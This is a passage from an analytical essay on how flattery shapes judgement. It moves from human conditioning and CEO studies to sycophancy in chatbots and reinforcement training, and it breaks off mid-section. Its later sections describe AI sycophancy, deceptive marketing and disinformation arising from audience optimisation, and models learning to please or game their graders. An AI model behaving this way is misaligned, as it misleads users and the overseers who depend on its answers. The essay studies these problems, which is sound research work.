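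Later researchers asked whether approval affects whom people talk to. Under the matching law, first found in pigeons, a speaker with two listeners should direct about three-quarters of her talk to the one who gives three-quarters of the approving remarks. Conger and Killeen (1974) found something close to this in half-hour discussions with five participants, but only towards the end of each stretch of approval. In *Allocation of speech in conversation* (2017), Simon and Baum filmed nine German speakers in two 90-minute sessions each and found no systematic relation between approval and talk. Their participants talked more to whichever listener talked less.

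Nine people is a small sample, and choosing a listener is different from choosing a plan. But Simon and Baum worked from film, while Verplanck relied on marks in margins, and they found no effect of approval. Other studies have given mixed results. Spoken approval is at best an unreliable reward in conversation, and certainly weaker than Verplanck's figures suggest.

### Whether people have to notice

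Verplanck thought it important that none of his speakers knew what was happening. Some got angry when the agreement stopped, but none showed signs of realising that they were in an experiment. When Verplanck casually described the method to someone, the listener tried it on him, and he changed as the others had without noticing.

Verplanck's evidence that approval works without the speaker noticing is weaker than it looks. He told the students running the experiment to break off if a speaker became suspicious, which would have removed some of the people who noticed. He also doesn't report questioning the speakers afterwards. A speaker can notice that a listener likes hearing opinions, and offer more of them, without suspecting an experiment.

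That possibility started a long dispute. In *The Reinforcing Effect of Two Spoken Sounds on the Frequency of Two Responses* (1955), Greenspoon asked people to say words and murmured "mm-hmm" after every plural noun. They produced more plurals, apparently without knowing why. But Dulany found that most of those who produced more plurals had taken the murmur as a sign to stay on the same topic. A speaker who says "diamonds", hears "mm-hmm" and goes on to "rubies" and "pearls" has the wrong theory about what earns approval, but still produces plural nouns. A researcher who asks only whether the speaker noticed the plurals will record her as unaware.

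Much then depended on how researchers asked people about their awareness. Levin, and later Spielberger and Levin, asked people four brief questions after a session and found that some who seemed unaware had changed their behaviour. When they followed up with more specific questions, the effect appeared only among people who had noticed what earned approval. Greenspoon objected that probing questions can suggest the answer. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* reports an attempt to avoid this by measuring awareness with a new, objective instrument instead of an interview. Participants made up sentences, and the experimenter rewarded one kind. Again, only aware participants produced more of that kind, and extra rounds of reward did not change how much they produced.

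These results are hard to explain by reinforcement, because a habit should grow with more rewards, whether or not the person works out the rule. They aren't conclusive, since people might notice the rule because they had already started to follow it. An experiment by Ekman, Krasner and Ullmann provides stronger evidence. They told some participants in advance that the experimenter would say "mm-hmm" after whatever he was studying, which was emotional words. Participants who thought the study measured their personal problems used fewer emotional words, while those who thought it measured their empathy used more. The effect of the "mm-hmm" therefore depended on what people thought it would reveal about them.

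Much of what looked like conditioning in these experiments may therefore have been cooperation, with students working out what the experimenter wanted and doing it. A leader has much less reason to please a subordinate than a student has to please a researcher. If approval worked only by making people want to please whoever gives it, it should work mostly on the less powerful person.

Awareness doesn't protect the company head. She may know exactly why Aide B is clapping, but to escape she needs the applause not to affect her choice. These experiments mostly show that people who notice the pattern respond to it more.

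Verplanck answered his critics in *Unaware of where's awareness* (1962). He argued that the rule a person states is itself behaviour that others can reward, separately from what the person does. He and Stuart Oskamp gave students 110 trading cards to sort into two piles. Before placing each card, the students had to announce the rule they were following. For one group, the experimenter said "Right" or "Wrong" according to the announced rule, wherever the card then went. For another group, he judged only where they put the card. After ten correct answers in a row, he also began to say "Wrong" to four in every ten correct answers.

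In the second fifty of these later trials, the students rewarded for their rules announced the correct rule 92 per cent of the time but put the card in the correct pile only 77 per cent of the time. Those rewarded for their placements chose the correct pile 72 per cent of the time but announced a rule that would reliably have led to it only 48 per cent of the time. If leaders are similar, an aide who praises a leader for talking about caution may encourage the talk more than cautious decisions.

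The experiment is good evidence that reward can lead people to say one thing and do another. It is weaker evidence that reward can create a habit that goes against what a person believes, because the students were trying to get the cards right, and a sensible person who keeps hearing "Wrong" after correct answers will start trying something else.

More recent researchers have asked whether people can learn from reward when they can't consciously see the cue that predicts it. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people could learn to win money and avoid losing it this way if their attention was in the right place. But *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* reports that participants who couldn't consciously see the cues learned nothing, and that their heart rate did not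 differ between reward and punishment. In *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, people who hadn't noticed which signal came before something unpleasant showed no sign of having learned the connection, though that study tested fear, not reward. These studies don't bear directly on flattery, which its target can see and hear, but they make it harder to assume that people form habits without noticing anything.

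### What "good" tells the speaker

Another possible explanation for why people say more of what earns praise is that praise gives them information. When a listener says "good" after an opinion, the speaker learns something about what the listener thinks.

In *Verbal Reinforcement and Interviewer Bias*, Hildum and Brown (1956) compared two responses to people's answers about an educational philosophy. Saying "good" made the answers more favourable to it, but saying "mm-hmm" had no effect. "Good" may be the stronger reward, but it also reveals much more about the interviewer's opinion, since people murmur "mm-hmm" even at things they disagree with.

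Insko and Cialdini (1969), in *A Test of Three Interpretations of Attitudinal Verbal Reinforcement*, turned this into a two-factor theory. The first factor is information, because "good" shows which side the interviewer is on. The second is rapport, because "good" also makes the conversation friendlier, which makes people more willing to agree with the interviewer. On this theory, people should learn as much from a frown after every answer on one side as from a "good" after every answer on the other, but change their minds less, because a frown creates no warmth.

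The theory requires people to read "good" as a sign of the interviewer's opinion. *Reinforcement and prior information in the judgment of others' attitudes* (Ostrom and Goldstein, 1970) tested whether they do. Each of the 90 participants, all women students, met a friendly young man who posed as another participant but worked for the researchers. The two then exchanged questionnaires about themselves and their opinions. The researchers had forged his answers to agree with most of hers, in order to make her like him.

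One item concerned pay television. A third of the women read that he strongly favoured it, a third read that he strongly opposed it, and the researchers removed the item for the rest. A rigged draw always made him the interviewer. He then read out twelve statements about pay television from behind a partition that hid his face. He said "good" to some women after every answer in favour of pay television, and to others after every answer against it.

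Afterwards the women estimated his opinion. Those he had rewarded for favourable answers thought it was more favourable than did those he had rewarded for unfavourable ones. This held in all three groups, including the women who had already seen his opinion in writing. People evidently take "good" as a sign of the speaker's view even when they think they already know that view.

This supports the first step of Insko and Cialdini's theory, but it doesn't show that the women's own opinions changed only because of what they inferred about his. The word "good" tells people what the listener thinks, and they could also find it rewarding. An ordinary experiment with "good" therefore can't isolate the effect of reinforcement.

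The same problem affects a leader, who may take an aide's applause as a sign that the project is sound. She also comes to like an aide who praises her warmly, and may start to give his views more weight. People can rarely be sure that real applause is uninformative, so it is hard to say how much of its effect is reward and how much is information.

### How far praise alone can go

People repeat acts they know are bad for them, as when a gambler who knows the odds goes back to the machine. Researchers have not convincingly shown that praise alone is strong enough to cause this, once the listener's opinion and the wish to please are ruled out.

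A convincing experiment would give people a choice where they know one option costs them money. A machine would praise that option, and everybody would know that a coin toss had decided which option it praised. The praise would then carry no information, and people would have nobody to please by following it. If they still drifted towards the costly option, and kept choosing it for a while after the praise stopped, that would be Aide B's effect. None of the experiments above meets these conditions.

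Until someone runs that experiment, the reinforcement channel in adults is plausible, but the evidence that praise alone drives it is weak. It is more plausible for quick, frequent acts than for slow, rare ones. The company head decides about her project four times a year, so ten rounds of applause would take two and a half years, and she has weeks to look at the figures before each decision. A habit is less likely to form under those conditions. But she might interrupt people, or open a meeting with her own opinion, ten times in a week. She does these things quickly and with little thought, and the laughter or nodding follows at once. If praise forms habits in leaders, it probably forms habits like these first. A leader who has learned to cut people off will hear fewer objections, even from staff who would have told her the truth.

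## Self-image: what praise does to a person's view of themselves

Aide C gave the company head the true figures and did not react to her decisions. But he praised her rare judgement so often that she came to believe her leadership tripled the project's chances of success.

People use the word "vanity" for several different conditions. A flattered learner may overestimate her ability, which can happen even without an ego, as with a student whose teachers all marked too generously. She may also have an ego, a motive to think well of herself, which could lead her to examine criticisms closely and accept compliments without question. Or she may feel entitled, meaning she thinks the rules for other people don't apply to her.

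These conditions can occur separately. A chess champion may know exactly how good he is and still think he shouldn't have to turn up on time. Someone with a low opinion of himself may badly want a higher one. Suppose the company requires managers to stop any project with less than a 10 per cent chance of success. An entitled company head could accept that her project has a 4 per cent chance, whoever runs it, but continue because she thinks the rule applies only to her subordinates. Learning the truth about the project and herself would correct an overestimate, but it would not stop her.

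### Flattered chief executives

The most detailed evidence about real leaders comes from the survey by Park and colleagues. In January 2001 they sent questionnaires to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with sales of more than $100 million, and 572 replied. To follow what each one did next, they dropped those who left within three years. They also dropped those for whom they had too few replies from outside directors, which left 451.

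They also surveyed the people most likely to have flattered the chief executive: directors who sat on a board with him or her, and senior managers who had talked to him or her in the past year. They asked how often in the past twelve months each person had, for example, paid a compliment that slightly exaggerated the chief executive's insight. The 3,135 who replied said they had paid an average of 3.6 such compliments each, and had agreed with the chief executive on a strategic issue 3.3 times when they didn't fully share his or her view.

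Most of these people worked at other companies. Subordinates were a small part of the group, and leaving them out did not change the results. The study is therefore mainly evidence about flattery by peers, who might want a recommendation for a board seat, and weaker evidence about yes-men who depend on the boss for their jobs.

Park and colleagues measured what they call self-enhancement by asking both the chief executives and these peers to rate the chief executive's judgement and leadership, on a scale from "well below average" to "perhaps the best". A chief executive's score was the gap between the two ratings. Because the score compares self-opinion with other people's opinion rather than with actual ability, an executive whose peers underrated him would also score high.

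Chief executives who received more flattery had a wider gap between their opinions of themselves and their peers' private opinions of them. The peers' opinions were no lower than average, so the wider gap must have come from the executives' higher opinions of themselves. When their companies did worse than competitors, executives with wider gaps changed strategy less over the next two years. Park and colleagues measured changes in strategy from company accounts, including spending on research, advertising and equipment, the level of debt and the mix of products.

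Companies that changed less went on to perform worse, and their boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive. Where performance was already low, chief executives who received one standard deviation more flattery than average were 64 per cent more likely to be dismissed, so a risk of 10 per cent, for example, would become about 16 per cent.

False reports about the company don't seem to explain this. Park's team counted how often colleagues brought each chief executive bad news about results, competitors, the industry or the strategy itself. Flattered executives heard as much bad news as the others. They apparently had the facts but did less about them, as they would under Aide C's influence.

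Executives weren't randomly assigned to receive flattery, so something else may have caused both the flattery and the overconfidence. An executive who became known during a market boom might attract admirers and also overrate himself. Overconfident people might also invite flattery. Park and colleagues checked this by controlling for signs of narcissism and, for 313 of the executives, for how much they had overrated themselves the year before. The results held, which makes it less likely that overconfidence came first but doesn't rule out every other cause.

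Reinforcement could also be involved, because some of the flattery praised past strategic decisions, much as Aide B did. In the study, flattery had a correlation of −0.29 with later change in strategy, while self-enhancement had a correlation of 0.24 with flattery and −0.26 with change. On these figures alone, self-enhancement accounts for only about a sixth of the link between flattery and an unchanged strategy. This rough calculation understates its role, because it ignores the finding that self-enhancement mattered more when the company was doing badly. Even so, much of the link may have another explanation, such as reinforcement.

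Park and colleagues treat self-enhancement and overconfidence as essentially the same thing, so their measure can't distinguish an executive who wanted to feel brilliant from one who simply believed what his colleagues told him. It also doesn't measure entitlement.

### Is it only false information about oneself?

If an executive simply believed her colleagues, the self-image channel might be just the information channel applied to an unusual subject, the executive herself. Aide C would give the company head false evidence about her ability, and she would reason from it as she would from false sales figures.

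Park and colleagues cite research showing that people scrutinise a compliment less if they have already heard it from others, and overestimate how widely the opinion is shared. If a leader hears the same praise from ten people who all want a board seat and counts it as ten independent opinions, she makes the same error as a leader who mistakes yes-men for honest advisers. One-sided examples like those in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* could also make her more certain of her own talent, however well she reasons.

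Other research that Park and colleagues cite is harder to explain this way. When people hear something flattering, they tend to search their memories for past successes that support it. Someone who only wanted an accurate estimate would look for failures too.

A person with no ego should treat good and bad news about herself alike, as she would treat news about anything else. Eil and Rao (2011) tested this in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*. They ranked people by their scores on an intelligence test or by how attractive other participants found them. Each person estimated their own rank, then revised the estimate several times, each time after learning whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen participant. In a control condition, the rank was assigned at random, so nobody had reason to care about it.

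People revised their estimates roughly as Bayes's rule requires after good news, but erratically after bad news, when they took little account of how strong the evidence was and became reluctant to learn more. None of this happened with the meaningless ranks. It also made no difference whether the news agreed with what people already believed, so ordinary confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing opinion, doesn't explain the result.

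In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) report a larger experiment with 656 students. After an intelligence test, the students estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received four messages about whether they had, each with a 75 per cent chance of being correct. On average they revised their beliefs only about 35 per cent as much as they should have, and about 15 per cent more after good news than after bad. Both biases were much weaker when the messages concerned a robot's score.

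A difference of 15 per cent is small, but it adds up, even when reports are honest and balanced and nobody is flattering the person who gets them. Suppose a chief executive thinks she is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half of her profession. She then gets twenty independent reports, each with a 75 per cent chance of being correct. Ten put her in the top half and ten in the bottom. If she weighed them evenly, she would still think her chance of being in the top half was 50 per cent. If she gives each bad report its proper weight and each good one 15 per cent more, she ends up 84 per cent sure that she is in the top half. If she also reacts to all the reports as weakly as the students did, she ends up about 64 per cent sure.

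However, other researchers have not found the same bias. Ertac (2011), in *Does Self-Relevance Affect Information Processing?*, found that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared news about people's ability, their money and neutral facts. He found no difference among the three, and people again gave somewhat more weight to bad news. If ego changes how people take in feedback, the effect doesn't appear in every experiment.

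Part of the disagreement may come from timing, since an experiment that ends within an hour would miss changes that appear later. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an intelligence test and asked some of them about their performance straight away and others a month later. Good and bad feedback both changed beliefs at first. After a month, the effect of good feedback remained, but that of bad feedback had largely faded, and people were worse at remembering the bad feedback. Paying them to remember accurately reduced the difference, so they had not simply lost the memory.

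A leader usually has much longer than a month to forget criticism. She might accept a poor review in January and by summer remember mainly the compliments. In that case, telling her the truth about herself would work, but someone would have to keep repeating it.

### Praise that people know is empty

If praise affected self-image only by giving people information, it would have no effect on people who knew it meant nothing. Fogg and Nass (1997) tested something close to this in *Silicon Sycophants*. They had 41 people work with a computer to improve an animal guessing game by suggesting questions. The computer praised some of them and told them the praise reflected the quality of their suggestions. It gave others the same kind of praise, but the researchers had told them beforehand that the feedback had nothing to do with what they did. A third group received only neutral messages.

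People who knew the praise was empty still felt better than those who got neutral messages, and they thought they had performed better. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise.

This is unusually direct evidence against the idea that praise works only by informing people. Reinforcement is also unlikely to explain the higher self-ratings, since the praise did not favour good suggestions over bad ones. But each group had only about 14 people, and they rated themselves immediately afterwards. Praise may have put them in a good mood that made them rate everything more highly, including the computer. Some may also have half forgotten the warning. Fogg and Nass did not test whether anyone went on to make a worse decision, so the experiment shows a change in self-image but not that the change does harm.

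### People flattered by chatbots

Researchers can use chatbots to assign flattery at random, which nobody could do to a chief executive. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments on how people judge their own behaviour in a quarrel.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but participants didn't know this. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise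 or otherwise make amends.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right: difference after endorsement | Willingness to make amends: difference after endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

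These effects are large for a single reply or a short conversation, though they were smallest in the most realistic experiment. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In their letters, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsement.

The figures compare endorsement with criticism, so they don't show how much of the difference came from each. Criticism may account for some of it by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

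False information remains a plausible explanation for these results. A person unsure whether she behaved badly can reasonably take an adviser's opinion as evidence. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they left out facts that might have changed her mind. Participants who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, as we would expect if they treated its opinion as evidence. Neither a warm, human style nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI changed how right participants felt. Reinforcement can't explain much of what happened after a single reply, though it might have contributed over eight rounds. Participants could also feel they were right about one quarrel without having a higher opinion of themselves.

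*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how people saw themselves. Its three experiments had 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183 participants, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). People briefly discussed a divisive political issue, such as gun control, with a chatbot that either affirmed or challenged their views. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

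*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports small changes in people's political opinions, though after only one brief conversation with a chatbot. The agreeable chatbot made their attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. An ordinary GPT-4o chatbot with no instructions to agree did not significantly increase extremity.

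The agreeable chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average in intelligence, empathy and other desirable traits. This is closer to Aide C's effect, because the conversations were about politics and gave little evidence about anyone's empathy. But even someone without vanity might reason that she must be fairly intelligent if an apparently knowledgeable chatbot agrees with her about health care.

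In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues had some agreeable chatbots supply facts that supported the person's opinion and others offer only validation. The facts were the main reason people's political opinions became more extreme and certain, while the validation was the reason they enjoyed the conversation. The comparison did not establish whether the facts or the validation had raised people's opinion of themselves.

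Chatbots often flatter users more directly in the conversations that go worst. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people whose conversations with chatbots had drawn them into delusions. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One told a user that an idea was the sort that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These logs can't show whether the flattery caused the delusions, because they don't include people who heard the same things and came to no harm.

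Most conversations with chatbots are far less dramatic, and some improve people's judgement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that on questions with a correct answer, using an ordinary, measurably sycophantic model made people more accurate on average and also more confident. Greater confidence is justified if a person is right more often. On those tasks, the useful information in the model's answers evidently outweighed the flattery. A chief executive gets no such information from someone who praises her strategy because he wants a board seat.

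### Feeling exempt from the rules

None of these experiments shows that praise makes people feel entitled. Someone who won't apologise because she thinks she did nothing wrong still accepts that people who do wrong should apologise. An entitled person would admit she did wrong but think that she, in particular, didn't owe anyone an apology.

The closest evidence is about children. In *Origins of Narcissism in Children* (2015), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues surveyed 565 Dutch children and their parents four times at six-month intervals. Some parents overvalued their children, seeing them as more special than other children and deserving of better treatment. These children later became somewhat more narcissistic, which included feeling entitled to privileges. Children whose parents were warm towards them developed higher self-esteem instead.

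On this evidence, people may learn entitlement from being treated as superior rather than from being liked. But the overvaluing parents presumably meant what they said, and children are easier to shape than chief executives. Parents and children also share genes, which could account for some of the link. Years of hearing "you're not like other managers" could plausibly teach an adult to expect exemptions, but the evidence for this is thin.

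### How an inflated self-image makes the other channels worse

A false belief about oneself does more damage than most false beliefs because people use their opinion of their own judgement to decide whom to believe. A company head with the wrong sales figures would lose money on one project, but if she overestimates her own judgement, she will misread evidence about all her projects.

Suppose a leader's adviser is equally likely to be competent, and right nine times in ten, or careless, and right half the time. He tells her that her project is unsound. If she was 80 per cent sure it was sound, she should now be 63 per cent sure. If Aide C had persuaded her to trust her own judgement so much that she was 95 per cent sure, she should still be 89 per cent sure. In the earlier example, a project was worth accepting only if the leader was more than 75 per cent sure it was sound. With the same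 stakes, she would cancel the project in the first case and go ahead in the second.

The two leaders also judge the adviser differently after his objection. The first puts the chance that he is competent at 34 per cent, and the second at 22 per cent. Both have applied Bayes's rule correctly, but the second leader has more reason to stop consulting him, and she would then miss his warnings about other projects. A leader with an inflated self-image can therefore start with an honest staff and end up with yes-men, because the people who agree with her seem more competent.

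The flattered executives that Park and colleagues studied still received as much bad news as anyone else. Their overconfidence seems to have affected how they used bad news before it affected how much they received. People who choose their own advisers may more easily lose access to bad news. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the endorsing replies as better and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the source for advice. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed some users for three weeks. Those who talked to an agreeable chatbot came to find interacting with other people harder. The study used a neutral chatbot for comparison, so the unpleasantness of being criticised can't explain the result.

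An inflated self-image also strengthens reinforcement, because the person feels less of the losses that would otherwise discourage a mistake. Park and colleagues argue that overconfident executives blame poor results on the industry, or on subordinates who carried out the strategy badly. In the earlier example of habit, each round brought the company head applause worth 0.8 and a loss of 1, and after ten rounds she had a 33 per cent chance of continuing. If she blames other people for half of each loss, she feels a loss of only 0.5, which the applause outweighs, and her chance of continuing after ten rounds is 74 per cent.

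Entitlement also removes the checks that might have corrected the other problems. Companies use outside audits and independent project reviews partly because managers can't always trust their staff or themselves. A company head who thinks these are only for lesser managers may never find out that Aide A falsified the figures.

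## Approval as a training signal: reinforcement in AI systems

Researchers have not convincingly shown that praise alone can train an adult to repeat a mistake she recognises. The effect of approval on an AI system is much less doubtful, because developers design the training to make approved answers more likely. It is less clear how far this effect spreads to other answers, and whether the system ends up pursuing approval for its own sake.

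Here the AI system is in the company head's place and its raters are in Aide B's, though raters seldom mean to flatter. A rater may approve a wrong answer because she is tired, or because she shares the mistake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a subtler cause in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The scores people give often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Suppose a rater wants accurate medical advice and believes that good doctors sound sure of themselves. She will give confident answers higher scores, and the system will learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

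### How approval shifts the answers

Developers often train on approval with a brake. They reward the model for high scores but penalise it for moving away from the model they started with, so that it doesn't drift into nonsense that happens to score well. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the score that raters give the answer. Training then tries to make

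Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

as large as possible. The first sum is the average score. The second measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. For that to hold, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

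Each answer's new probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model starts out giving the right answer to a question 90 per cent of the time and a pleasing wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and raters score the wrong answer 0.5 higher. With β at 0.5, the wrong answer's odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its share rises from 10 to about 23 per cent. With β at 0.1, the same rater error multiplies the odds by e⁵, about 148, and the share reaches about 94 per cent. The table also covers a wrong answer that was rare to begin with.

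| β | Factor by which the odds grow | Final share, starting from 10% | Final share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 58% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 13% |

Approval can't reinforce an answer that the starting model never gives, however much raters would have liked it. Similarly, in experiments on reasoning, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning works largely by selecting among strategies the model had already learned in pretraining, sometimes using different strategies for different problems. Approval is therefore most dangerous where the model already occasionally makes a mistake that raters like. This may be why Yang and Zehr found sycophancy before preference training began, since approval can amplify a tendency it didn't create.

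Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels out when they are rescaled. The constant-praise test therefore gives much the same result for the model as for the company head, since the model learns nothing from raters who praise everything equally.

Training can make a wrong answer less common even if most raters miss the error. Suppose raters who spot it score the wrong answer 1 point below the right one, while the rest score it 0.5 above. If 40 per cent spot it, the wrong answer's average score is 0.1 lower than the right one's, and with β at 0.1 its share falls to about 4 per cent. If only 20 per cent spot it, its average is 0.2 higher and its share rises to 45 per cent. With these scores, the wrong answer's share falls only if more than a third of raters spot the error.

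These figures show the direction of the pressure but aren't forecasts, because developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum and often use a reward model's predicted score instead of a person's rating. But the formula has no term for what the model has learned about the truth, and neither does the reward in real training. A model can therefore have all the information it needs to answer correctly and still become more likely to give the pleasing answer.

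### Why empty praise counts in full

When Aide B claps, the company head can try to ignore it by reminding herself that he always claps. This may not work, since the people in Fogg and Nass's experiment felt better after praise they knew was empty.

A language model has no such opportunity during the update. In the simplest method, the model writes an answer y, somebody or something scores it, and the training program changes the weights by

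η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y).

Here r is the score, b is an average score, and η sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. The weights move in that direction if the score is above average and in the opposite direction if it is below.

The rater's approval enters this calculation only as the number r, so a considered judgement, a lie and a slip of the finger have the same effect if they produce the same number. A separate program does the calculation after the model has finished writing, so the model doesn't read the rating and decide what to make of it.

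The model can't mark down a score after receiving it, so any scepticism has to come from somewhere else. Developers can drop careless raters or give experts more weight. They can also describe the reward to the model beforehand, which can change what it learns more broadly. The model can affect the update through what it writes, since approval can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives.

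Letting the model judge its own work may not fix the problem. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered questions, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9. These ratings were used as the training reward. Even before training, 42 of its 71 clear ratings were nines. Zhong ran the training 60 times from the same model with the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. One took on the persona of a loyal Party member, another produced strings of hyphenated words, and a third began awarding itself "a full Band 10/10" in the text of its answers.

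Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model this small is a poor judge, but the results are consistent with the math. The formula has a single best policy when the rater stays the same, but when the learner rates its own output, each update also changes the rater, so the effects of small accidents early in training can compound.

### The thumbs-up that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

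OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. The question is the same as before, β is 0.1, and a pleasing wrong answer starts with a 10 per cent share. The primary signal scores the wrong answer 0.5 below the right one, and user feedback scores it 0.5 above. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, training cuts the wrong answer's share to 0.6 per cent. Reducing that weight to 60 per cent raises the share to only about 4 per cent, so the change looks safe. A second reduction of the same size,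 to 40 per cent, raises the share to 23 per cent.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the clicks contributed. The company called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment in which it trained the same model without the new signal. It said the update also made other changes, including to the model's memory of users, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases.

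The account also shows how approval misled the developers. Before the release, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to release the model based on the users' response. User approval had helped train the model, and it then helped persuade the company that the training had gone well.

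OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This changed the model's context and reduced much of the harm. The company then spent about a day restoring the previous version, which replaced the weights. A bad habit in a widely used model can reach far more people than one that a leader picks up from an aide and takes into a single office. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

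### Training for an audience

GPT-4o's raters were users who happened to click a rating. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of optimising language models solely for audience approval, using simulated competitions for customers, voters or social media engagement.

| Simulated setting | Gain with the audience | What rose alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
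| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The rises in bad behaviour are larger than the gains that came with them, but the two columns aren't directly comparable. The figures are relative increases, so a behaviour that nearly tripled may still be rare. A simulated electorate may also be easier or harder to mislead than a real one.

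The misconduct appeared even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful. Telling the company head the real figures did not stop Aide B's applause from influencing her, and an instruction to be honest seems similarly weak against training that rewards dishonesty. The instruction is only part of the context, while the training has changed the weights that determine how the model responds to it. Still, a model could have followed the instruction, and stronger or more specific wording might have worked better.

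### Why some habits spread further than others

A customer who buys because of a false claim rewards that claim directly. A trait can also become more common without causing the reward, if it tends to occur in answers that earn it.

The formula gives the exact rate at which a trait spreads. Let p be the share of answers with the trait, and d their average score minus the average score of answers without it. As the training pressure 1/β increases, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)d. The trait therefore spreads whenever d is positive, regardless of why answers with it score higher.

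Even raters who never make a mistake can train a model to always agree with users. Suppose that users state an opinion with each question and are right 80 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers are right 75 per cent of the time. Agreeing with the user will then earn higher average scores than working the answer out. A model that learned each question separately would agree only where the user was right. But a neural network uses the same weights for every question, so it may learn the simpler rule of always agreeing, even when the user is wrong.

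Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and three other organisations propose a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It lets researchers measure the separate training pressures that make a trait spread, which they have mostly discussed in words. The team reports confirming the framework in experiments on several training set-ups and models. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

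Working out what the scorer will reward is a strategy that a model can use on any task. Flattery is narrower because it helps only when there is somebody to flatter, and a trick for passing one set of software tests is useless in an essay.

Suppose a narrow trick starts out 1,000 times as common as this general strategy, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever works in it. After 12 rounds on a single kind of task, both have doubled 12 times, and the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 12 rounds are instead spread over 12 kinds of task, each with its own such trick, every trick doubles only once, while the general strategy doubles in every round. It grows 4,096-fold and ends up about twice as common as any of the tricks. This assumes that a rare strategy grows as fast, in proportion, as a common one, which may not hold in real training. *Physics of RL* uses a more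 careful toy model and similarly finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it is at the start.

### Models that side with the grader

A model that has learned to please its scorer would be hard to tell from one with many habits that happen to please. The same problem arose with the company head, and telling her that Aide B was leaving would help to solve it.

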